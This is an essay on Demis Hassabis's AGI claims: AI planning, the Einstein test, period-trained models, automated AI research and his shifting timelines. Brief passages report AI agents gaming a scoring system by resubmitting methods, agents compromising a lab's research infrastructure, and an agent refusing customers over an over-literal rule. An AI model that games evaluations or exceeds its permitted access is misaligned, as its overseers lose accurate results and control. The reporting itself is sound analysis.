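GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent about $65 per business on advertising and turned away customers because it read a rule about 24-hour delivery too literally. Fable found buyers for funeral programmes and building-permit reports, but spent more on advertising than it earned. About 1.7% of people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with perhaps 4% for a typical human-run business.

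These results show poor commercial judgment, but they are weak evidence about planning over long periods. Three days is very early to judge a company. A founder who spends $200 on advertising in the first week and makes a profit by the third month has planned well, but would have lost to Astra here. There was also no comparison group of human founders with the same budget and rules, and many such founders would probably have lost money too.

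Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real, ordinary office tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities. Evidently, high scores on tests with clear goals don't guarantee good work when someone has to judge the whole result. This agrees with what METR found.

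### Whether Hassabis's claim of May still holds

The claim that AI can't plan far ahead is no longer true in general. Agents can now carry out projects that would take people years, given a clear goal and a reliable way to check the work. The best models can also discover the rules of a small unfamiliar world and plan in it more efficiently than most people. Hassabis had reasonable evidence in May, but much of it turned out to depend on how models kept track of their own work, which developers improved within months.

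His claim still seems right about plans like the one in his Davos example, which run for years while other people change their minds and nobody can write down the rules. A model can turn a maze into a program, but it can't turn the job market of 2036 into one. Planning of this kind may need the better world model he wants, including the ability to plan in images.

There is little direct evidence either way, and some of it will take a long time to gather. GPT-6.2 first appeared in ARC Prize's results on 17 November 2026, so nobody can have observed it pursuing a real plan for even a month. After two years of observation, developers will probably have replaced it several times. A simulation can cover a year much faster, but it includes only the surprises its designers thought of.

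## Asking new questions and the Einstein test

Hassabis considers asking the right question the hardest part of science. AI systems seldom choose what to aim for, because people usually give them the goal. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he gives their lack of this creativity as one reason why today's systems aren't close to AGI. One of his examples of a meaningful conjecture was the Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann proposed and a mathematician working with AI has since proved.

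### From move 37 to inventing Go

Hassabis often uses the game of Go to explain what he means. An AI can solve a problem someone has set, such as finding the winning move in a puzzle, and it can also find a strategy nobody had thought of. The hardest achievement would be to invent a game as elegant as Go.

AlphaGo found a new strategy in March 2016, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. One of its networks, which DeepMind had trained on human games, estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would choose AlphaGo's 37th move. AlphaGo's search could still find the move because each option's score includes the bonus cP√N / (1 + n), where c is a constant, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the position, and n is the number of times the search has tried the move. With c = 1 and P = 0.0001, an untried move has a bonus of only 0.001 after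 100 visits, but 0.1 after a million. A long enough search therefore tries even very unlikely moves, and keeps returning to those that lead to wins.

This works because the rules of Go define winning. There is no such built-in score for inventing a game, although a programmer can make one up. In 2007 Cameron Browne's program Ludi bred new board games by recombining the rules of existing ones, then rated them by playing them against itself. One of these, Yavalath, went on sale. Players win by getting four in a row but lose if they make three in a row first. Yavalath is clever but hardly rivals Go, and Browne supplied the measures of quality that Ludi used.

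### What the test asks

At Google I/O in May 2026, Hassabis told Axios' Mike Allen that people would recognise AGI by training a system on physics up to 1901 and seeing whether it could reach the insights Einstein began publishing in 1905. "Today's systems clearly can't," he said, though he saw no reason future ones wouldn't. In other versions of the test, the training data ends in 1910 or 1911, and the system has to come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

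The test suits Hassabis's definition of AGI because it requires a leap rather than a small improvement, and one human brain is known to have made that leap. Graders also know the answer already, so they don't have to wait years for experiments. In the interview that Sina paraphrases, Hassabis said a system that passed could suggest new hypotheses in today's physics, for example about dark matter.

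The choice of date determines which ideas and evidence the model starts with. In 1907 Einstein realised that acceleration mimics gravity, which he later called his happiest thought. A model trained on physics up to 1911 could learn this idea and special relativity from its training data, so it would start with two of the most important parts of the answer. A model with a 1901 cutoff would lack some of the evidence Einstein used. His 1905 argument that light comes in packets of energy drew on an experiment that Philipp Lenard published in 1902, so the organisers would have to leave this discovery out of the test or give the system Lenard's results.

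In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models can't make such discoveries at all. Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher, accepts that they can find patterns in data and derive the consequences of assumptions. He thinks a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but not invent those assumptions. Newton's theory of gravity was extremely accurate, and its one known failure was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing prediction errors would therefore have had almost no errors to learn from.

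This is a good argument against expecting a theory to emerge from data alone, but a weaker one against a model that can reason about contradictions. Zahavy himself thinks an AI could notice that a constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time, a conflict central to special relativity. He is right that noticing a problem is easier than fixing it, but his evidence doesn't show that models are "structurally incapable" of fixing it.

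### Building a model that knows only old physics

The leading models can't take the test because their training data is full of relativity. It requires a new model trained from scratch on old texts, and several groups have begun training them. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest such model they knew of, with 13 billion weights. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913*. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) used an earlier and much smaller model, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on old Polish texts, lists others. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model specifically to attempt Einstein's discoveries. Its model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, gives the size of its training data.

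| Model | Latest texts | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | Before 1900 | 22 billion |
| TypewriterLM | Before 1913 | 54 billion |
| GPT-1914 | 1914 | 26.5 billion |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 80 billion |
| talkie | 1930 | 260 billion |

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, almost 700 times as many as GPT-1900 was trained on. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A cutoff of 1901 would leave less text, and even the original ChatGPT was far weaker than today's models.

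Poor scans waste much of the existing text. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on the output of conventional scanning software performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same computing power. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to 70%. Newer scanning software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which could ruin the test.

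Modern knowledge also gets in through wrongly dated documents and through introductions that editors add to old books. Levine and colleagues filtered their data for anachronisms, yet talkie still produced some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues made a test with 2,344 historical events, partly to catch such leaks. But a general history test could miss the leaks that matter most here, such as a single modern footnote about curved spacetime.

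Post-training remains a problem even if the collection of texts is perfectly clean. Levine and colleagues used one modern Claude model to rate talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this process, an earlier version of talkie wrote in the style of internet lists. Verifiable rewards in mathematics might strengthen a model's reasoning more safely, because a proof checker can mark an argument without revealing any physics.

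### Hints and partial answers

A prompt can easily give away part of the answer. For example, asking why every observer measures the same speed of light supplies one of the two postulates of special relativity. A fairer prompt would describe all the puzzles physicists were discussing in 1901, including those that led nowhere, and let the system choose which to pursue.

Graders can also help a model by accident when they choose among its attempts. If a model finds the right idea in one of every 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 attempts. A grader who knows relativity will spot that attempt immediately. A physicist in 1905 would have had to pick it out from 999 wrong ones, so the system should have to pick it out itself.

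Some answers would be partly right. In 1887 an experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance thought to carry light. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains that Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shorten as they move through it. An object moving at 60% of the speed of light would shrink to 80% of its length, exactly enough to hide the expected effect.

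Special relativity uses the same factor in its formula for time:

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here t and x are the time and place of an event for one observer, t′ is its time for an observer moving at speed v, and c is the speed of light. According to Zahavy, earlier physicists such as Henri Poincaré treated t′ as a fictitious time that helped with calculations, whereas Einstein took it to be real time. A system could therefore write down the right formula without understanding that t′ is real. Graders could test this by asking what a clock moving at 60% of the speed of light shows after ten hours. The correct answer is that it shows eight hours because it really has run slow.

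General relativity would be even harder to grade. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption, and Einstein took two more years to correct the mistake. A strict grader would have failed him then. Graders should at least decide in advance how much each part of an answer is worth. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) did this when it tested whether teams of agents could rediscover the main findings of recent papers.

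### What the models have derived so far

Hla gave his model descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026). But it failed in most cases and often just imitated the language of old physics texts. Its best answers also relied a good deal on hindsight, because Hla had given it the thought experiment about a person in a lift that later helped lead Einstein to general relativity, and had used reinforcement learning to train versions of the model on the observations that 19th-century physics couldn't explain.

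Talkie can write very simple computer programs, although it was trained on texts that predate digital computers. Levine and colleagues gave it a few examples of Python and a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places. It wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is real but tiny generalisation, and all the correct programs were either one line long or slight changes to an example.

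These models are so weak that we can infer little from their failures about what GPT-6.2 Astra could have done if it had not been trained on Einstein's work. Hassabis may well be right that today's systems would fail the test, but nobody has given it to a strong model.

Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by hiding the answer in other ways. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms, though a model may still recognise them from its training data. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests using artificial worlds with hidden laws that cannot appear in any model's training data. *EurekaBench* (2026) has 26 long research tasks in fields from neuroscience to plasma physics. Current agents made more accurate predictions than the human scientists but drew far fewer scientific insights from the mechanisms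 they found. This result supports Hassabis's view more strongly than any result from models trained only on old text.

### Who did what in 2026

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed c above zero.

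The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). Because √log n keeps growing, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, but ignoring constants, n would have to exceed 10⁴³ before the exponent fell below a tenth of n. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every combination on any input that could fit in a computer. The result matters because many proofs that other problems are hard had relied on the hypothesis.

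According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand and check the proof. He recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis the proof refutes, to help. Impagliazzo found the first version impossible to read, so the group prepared a clearer one.

Five months earlier, an AI had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan considered this real conceptual progress, according to Science and Technology Daily. He said the AI had introduced some small new abstractions rather than just trying every possibility, though it had also drawn on ideas already in the literature.

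An OpenAI model also solved one of Henry Yuen's favourite problems. In 2016 he proved that the chance of winning many copies of a certain kind of quantum game at once falls as the number of copies grows, but he couldn't prove that it falls exponentially. Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the model's solution starts where his paper left off and gets past the limits of his method.

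| Result | Who chose the question | Who found the main idea | Who judged its worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis refuted | Impagliazzo and Paturi | An OpenAI model | Computer scientists, who had long relied on the hypothesis |
| Erdős's conjecture refuted | Erdős | An AI, drawing on published ideas | Mullainathan, among others |
| Quantum games | Yuen and others in his field | An OpenAI model, building on Yuen's proof | Yuen and others in his field |

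All three resemble move 37 more than the invention of Go, because the models found new ways to reach goals that people had set. But they are hard to reconcile with the view that AI only recombines what it has read. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also points out that recombining can be creative, since many human discoveries joined known facts in a new way.

### Conjectures that machines have made

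Computers have been generating conjectures since the 1980s. Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti calculated properties of networks and searched for inequalities that held in every example it had. Mathematicians wrote dozens of papers proving or refuting its conjectures. But Fajtlowicz had chosen the subject and the properties, and the program could not identify which conjectures would lead to new mathematics.

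Today's systems can propose explanations in much messier fields. In 2025 the microbiologist José Penadés asked Google's AI co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top suggestion matched what his team had found in the laboratory but not yet published. The hypothesis was useful, but Penadés had asked the question. The agents in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* had more freedom, though people still gave them the research area, and some of their findings matched human work published after their training data ended.

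It is hard to find a well-documented case in which an AI chose its own subject and proposed a conjecture that other researchers found fruitful. One reason may be that hardly anyone asks AI to do this. Companies get more attention for solving a famous problem than for posing a new one, and it can take decades to see whether a question was good. Models do generate small conjectures all the time while working on large problems, because a long proof depends on guessing which intermediate statements are true and useful. It is still unknown whether that skill extends to choosing a research topic.

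### Whether the test measures genius

The Einstein test seems to measure genius rather than general intelligence, since almost every human would fail it. Around 1900 there were roughly a thousand academic physicists in the world, and only Einstein wrote the papers of 1905. If a system could do any office job, learn any trade and raise a child, it would be odd to say it lacked general intelligence just because it hadn't discovered relativity.

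Hassabis's reply rests on his definition of AGI, which covers whatever human brains have achieved. Brains that evolved for hunting and gathering also invented science, and he told Manyika that people can't be sure a system is fully general until it matches that whole record. The position is consistent, but it makes the test a demanding standard of proof. A system that failed would fall short of the best human achievements but might still be as intelligent as an ordinary person.

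Even if a system passed the Einstein test, Hassabis would also want several examples of invention and a thorough search for weaknesses. He has said that problems with memory, reasoning and consistency would have to be solved before a system could pass, but the results of 2026 make this doubtful. Models with those weaknesses produced ideas that specialists had missed for decades, so a jagged system that miscounts the coffee mugs in a photograph might still discover relativity.

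His reply also affects how the test should work. If one success among a thousand physicists shows what human brains can do, developers should be allowed to run a thousand copies of their system. The copies would then have to read one another's papers and recognize which one deserved to be taken seriously, as physicists in 1905 did with the work of Einstein, then a patent clerk.

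## Whether AI research by AI can close the gaps

A company could also have a thousand copies of a model work on AI research, and they could be useful without being general. A model that can't predict how a ball will bounce can still write the training code for a video model that might be able to. Jagged systems could therefore help remove their own weaknesses, if this research mostly requires skills they are good at.

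Hassabis told Axios in May that he was seeing "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive. The engineers still decide what to build. In recursive self-improvement, AI repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance.

In August, people still chose the research goals, validated the results and ran the computing infrastructure, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. That week, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several colleagues to start Discovery Loop, a company that plans to automate AI research and apply the automated research to its own designs first.

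### Strengths and weaknesses in the research cycle

AI researchers choose a question, design an experiment, write the code, run it, interpret the results and decide what to do next. Agents help most with writing and running code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices. Agents also took over much of the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding help sessions for researchers because attendance had fallen.

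Agent hours measure effort, though, so an agent that makes no progress all day still adds a workday to the total. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, but that share is hard to interpret because a one-sentence decision can lead to a month of coding.

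*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models design experiments, which is a different skill from coding them. Models proposed experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate agent wrote and ran the code. Human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert on each problem was the baseline. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one chip. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached the same score in 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

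Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead could be small. The problems could be scored quickly and reliably, which is often not possible in real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the older Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had worked with the score available, and four problems are too few to rule out chance.

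Models were weaker at interpreting results. The best experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it could easily mistake random variation for improvement.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model label 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. This may therefore be due more to the projects being short and having a fixed goal than to any lack of imagination in models.

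### Choosing what to work on

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgments in which the researchers were strongly confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

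They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, or roughly 55 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, about nine pairs fewer. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, and Fable 5 was the best of many models, so it may have had no real advantage over guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of agents, so being good at carrying out tasks apparently doesn't make a model good at judging which research is worth doing.

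TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who can be wrong, and it doesn't show which proposals would have worked. However, other tests have also found weak judgment. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers open-ended work as well as coding. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models judge the methods in 1,099 machine-learning proposals. The models had a persistent bias towards optimism, according to the paper's summary. A laboratory that let them choose its projects might therefore waste a lot of computing on unsound ones.

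It is less clear which part of choosing what to research is hardest for AI models. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared models' proposals, based on AI literature up to 2025, with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, this test rewards models for predicting what people will do, so even a brilliant idea would score badly if nobody published it.

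### Agents that repaired smaller models

The most direct evidence that AI can fix faults in AI comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults in open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. Most of the faults, such as deception and flattery, concern behaviour more than ability. Two of them, making claims that a source doesn't support and answering confidently without signalling doubt, are close to an item on Hassabis's list, an AI's ability to know when it is unsure.

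For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same loop:

1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, then propose a training method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method, and have a monitor check the code against the rules.
3. Train the small model for about half an hour on one chip.
4. Send it to a separate program for scoring, and share the result.

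The score combined three to five tests. For each test, the program calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A rise from 40 to 70 out of 100 closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left even one test unimproved scored zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged general knowledge, school maths or the ability to follow instructions.

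For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had not been given. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

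The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers submitted 30 ideas, about four for each fault, and couldn't revise them after seeing a result, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. The agents also did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own. Once people had set the goal and the tests, the agents apparently didn't need help choosing an approach.

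A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from these 39 attempts, but agents that cheat more skilfully would be harder to catch.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and brought its safety score to 65%. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72% on the same ten faults. The result gives some support to the idea that each generation of models could help repair the next, at least where people already know what to test.

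### Bottlenecks

When AI speeds up part of a project, the whole project speeds up by less. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster without changing the rest. Those 60 days shrink to 6, the other 40 remain, and the project takes 46 days. It is about 2.2 times faster. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the work that becomes faster and s is how many times faster it becomes. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, the project would still take 40 days, a speed-up of only 2.5. Halving the other 40 days would help much more, cutting the total from 46 days to 26 and raising the speed-up to 3.8. Once coding is fast, better judgment about which experiments to run is worth more than still faster coding.

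Rising code output can therefore make progress look greater than it is. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise useful code output only to a limit. If researchers originally spent half their time on other work, that limit would be double the original output. A company that produces far more code than that is probably writing some it wouldn't have bothered with before.

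Computing power is another limit. A thousand agents may each have a promising idea, but they have to share the same chips, and a training run takes just as long when an agent designs it. Agents can partly make up for this by choosing better experiments. With a multiplier of 2.3, Opus 5.5 needs about 17 hours of computing where the expert needs 40. But that result comes from problems that fit on one chip. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, where each test takes far more computing.

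Automated research can also cause delays. After agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July, the company shut down the service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. Its computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

The best estimate of the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps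 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone sped up progress roughly 1.8 times. By the formula above, making about half of the work ten times faster would produce the same speed-up.

In an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the document, but only 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

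Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is a serious reply to the bottleneck argument, because the share of work that AI can't speed up may keep shrinking. Continued acceleration also depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose one improvement takes 12 months and makes later research 20% faster. If the next improvement needs 10% more work, it takes 11 months. If it needs 30% more, it takes 13 months, and progress slows even though AI is helping.

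METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, the kind models already do best. Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast on those tasks without getting any better at other things, such as predicting where a dropped spoon will land.

### Which gaps suit AI researchers

Chen and colleagues' agents could try 150 methods because each took about half an hour to train and a program scored the results. The gaps Hassabis identifies differ greatly in how well they suit this kind of work.

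| Gap | Quick automatic check | What would slow the work down |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing when it is unsure | Yes, with questions whose answers are known | Little |
| Consistency | Yes, with many versions of each question | Finding kinds of question nobody has tested |
| Memory | Yes for text, with facts planted in long histories | The cost of long runs, especially with video |
| Continual learning | Yes for forgetting | Skills that develop over months; training large models |
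| Understanding the physical world, physical skill | Partly, in simulations | Tests with real robots |
| Long-term planning | Partly, in games and simulated businesses | Plans that take years |
| Creativity | No | Experts disagree, and a question's value may take years to emerge |

Improving consistency looks like a particularly good project for agents. They could write thousands of reworded questions and test a new training method on them overnight. Chen and colleagues found that improving a model's score on one test didn't improve its scores on others, so the agents would need a varied set of questions, and some questions would have to be withheld from them.

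Memory is also a good problem for AI agents to work on, since much of it depends on ordinary software around the model. Continual learning is harder. An agent can measure within hours whether new training has damaged old skills, but it may take months to find out whether a model becomes a better video editor for one client.

Experiments on robots are slow, though buying more robots can partly fix this. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new method raises a robot's success rate at a one-minute task from 97% to 98%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, it needs about 3,800 attempts with each method, which take more than two and a half days of non-stop work per method. Testing 150 methods would take one robot over a year, but a hundred robots could do it in about four days.

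A laboratory can run a thousand copies of an AI to try a thousand four-year plans at once, but it still has to wait four years to see how any of them turns out. To learn sooner, AI researchers would have to rely on simulations, or on early signs that a plan is going well, and someone would first have to show that those signs can be trusted.

A laboratory might also think it had made an AI system creative when it hadn't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems working on hard-to-check problems could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The paper is about AI safety, but a system that generates exciting and worthless research questions would pose much the same problem.

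Hassabis's list makes the job easier in one respect, because agents don't have to work out for themselves that models need, for example, better memories. If better versions of known methods are enough, today's AI research agents, though uneven, are well suited to closing several of the gaps. If one or two big breakthroughs are needed, as Hassabis suspected in January, agents will have to find a new idea and recognise that it is good. They have done this in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm an idea within hours. A new way for models to learn might look worse than existing methods in small tests and show its value only after an expensive training run, so someone would have to back it before there was evidence that it worked.

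## What the gaps imply for AGI by 2030

Hassabis thinks AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs, yet he expects it within a few years. These views are consistent only if such breakthroughs come fairly often or turn out to be unnecessary.

### How his date moved

At a conference in May 2023, Hassabis predicted "very general systems in the next few years", as Fortune (2023) reported. In January 2025 he told an interviewer that AGI was probably three to five years away. By December he sounded more cautious. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) quotes him as calling AGI "quite close" but putting it five to ten years away.

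At Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, reminded Hassabis that a year earlier he had put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50%. He replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. In another talk that week, he again said AGI was five to ten years away, as Kahn reported. A month later he told a summit in New Delhi that it would take five to eight years, according to Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).

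After that, his forecasts moved closer. In April he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In May he told Fast Company Middle East that his date was 2030, plus or minus a year. The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years* draws a wider range from his interview with Semafor. In October he told The Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away and that he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

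Most of these forecasts count years from the day he spoke, so they are easier to compare as calendar dates.

| When he spoke | Forecast | Calendar dates |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3 to 5 years | Early 2028 to early 2030 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| January 2026 | 50% by the end of the decade | Even odds by the end of 2030 |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | Early 2031 to early 2036 |
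| February 2026 | 5 to 8 years | Early 2031 to early 2034 |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within 5 years | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2 to 5 years | Mid-2028 to mid-2031 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Hassabis's two January forecasts don't fit together. He gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving before the end of the decade, but he also said it was five to ten years away, which meant January 2031 at the earliest. The February range has the same problem. Perhaps he meant five years as his best guess and ten as a slow case, but he probably just uses round numbers without working out one from another.

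Hassabis's spring forecasts agree more closely. Three to five years from May 2026 is 2029 to 2031, the same range as 2030 plus or minus one year. Reports of the October interview say he shortened his forecast from "three to five" years to "two to three", which in effect compares October with May. The reports leave out the longer forecasts he gave in the winter, and Kanchwala notes that the exact path of his forecasts is disputed for this reason.

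How far Hassabis's forecast has moved depends on which earlier forecast it is compared with. The midpoint of his range moved from mid-2033 in December to spring 2029 in October, a shift of about four years in less than eleven months. Compared with his estimate of even odds by the end of 2030, the shift is under two years. The October range also lies entirely within the one he gave in January 2025, so someone who had heard only those two interviews would think he had hardly changed his mind.

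"Updating nearer and nearer" is also slightly odd for a forecaster. If he expects next year's evidence to bring the date closer, he should move it closer now. A forecaster who has taken the available evidence into account should be surprised about as often in one direction as in the other. Several updates in the same direction can still happen by chance, or because 2026 went faster than anyone could reasonably have expected.

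### Why he has become more confident

In May Hassabis told Axios that his forecast reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He pointed to agents, which had begun to work and he expected to be much more useful within a year. In an interview quoted by The AI Corner, he said he couldn't imagine the field deciding in a couple of years that its current methods were a dead end, although "one or 2 things" might still be missing.

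Progress over the summer gave him better reasons than these to move his date. When he spoke in May, leading models scored below 1% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, and by September one of them had an almost perfect score. Models also became far better at finding a passage in a very long text. Planning and memory were both on his list of missing capabilities, so this progress should have changed his estimate.

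澎湃新闻 also attributes the October forecast partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, Hassabis's drug discovery company. The outlet reports that Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May. Isomorphic says its drug-design system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of a protein binding to a drug-like molecule. But the system is specialised, so its success is weak evidence that a single system will soon be able to do everything a person can. Isomorphic was still planning its first trial in people.

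Hassabis also wants governments and economists to prepare for AGI quickly. "We don't have long to prepare", he said, according to Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO*. Preparing makes sense even if the chance of AGI by 2030 is only one in five, so someone who cares most about preparation may emphasise the early end of his range and still be sincere.

Hassabis has also given reasons for caution. At Davos he said that natural science would take longer to automate than coding or mathematics, because a new chemical compound may need a laboratory test. In April he called computing power the biggest bottleneck.

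### Even odds that a breakthrough is needed

In an interview with Bloomberg on 20 January, Hassabis gave two separate estimates of 50%. According to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), he put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, and also the chance that transformers alone would be enough to get there. In the spring he gave the same odds on whether AGI needed any further breakthroughs. The two estimates constrain each other:

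P = 0.5A + 0.5B

Here P is the chance of AGI by the end of 2030, A is that chance if no breakthrough is needed, and B is that chance if one or two are needed. Hassabis hasn't given figures for A or B, so the values below are assumptions.

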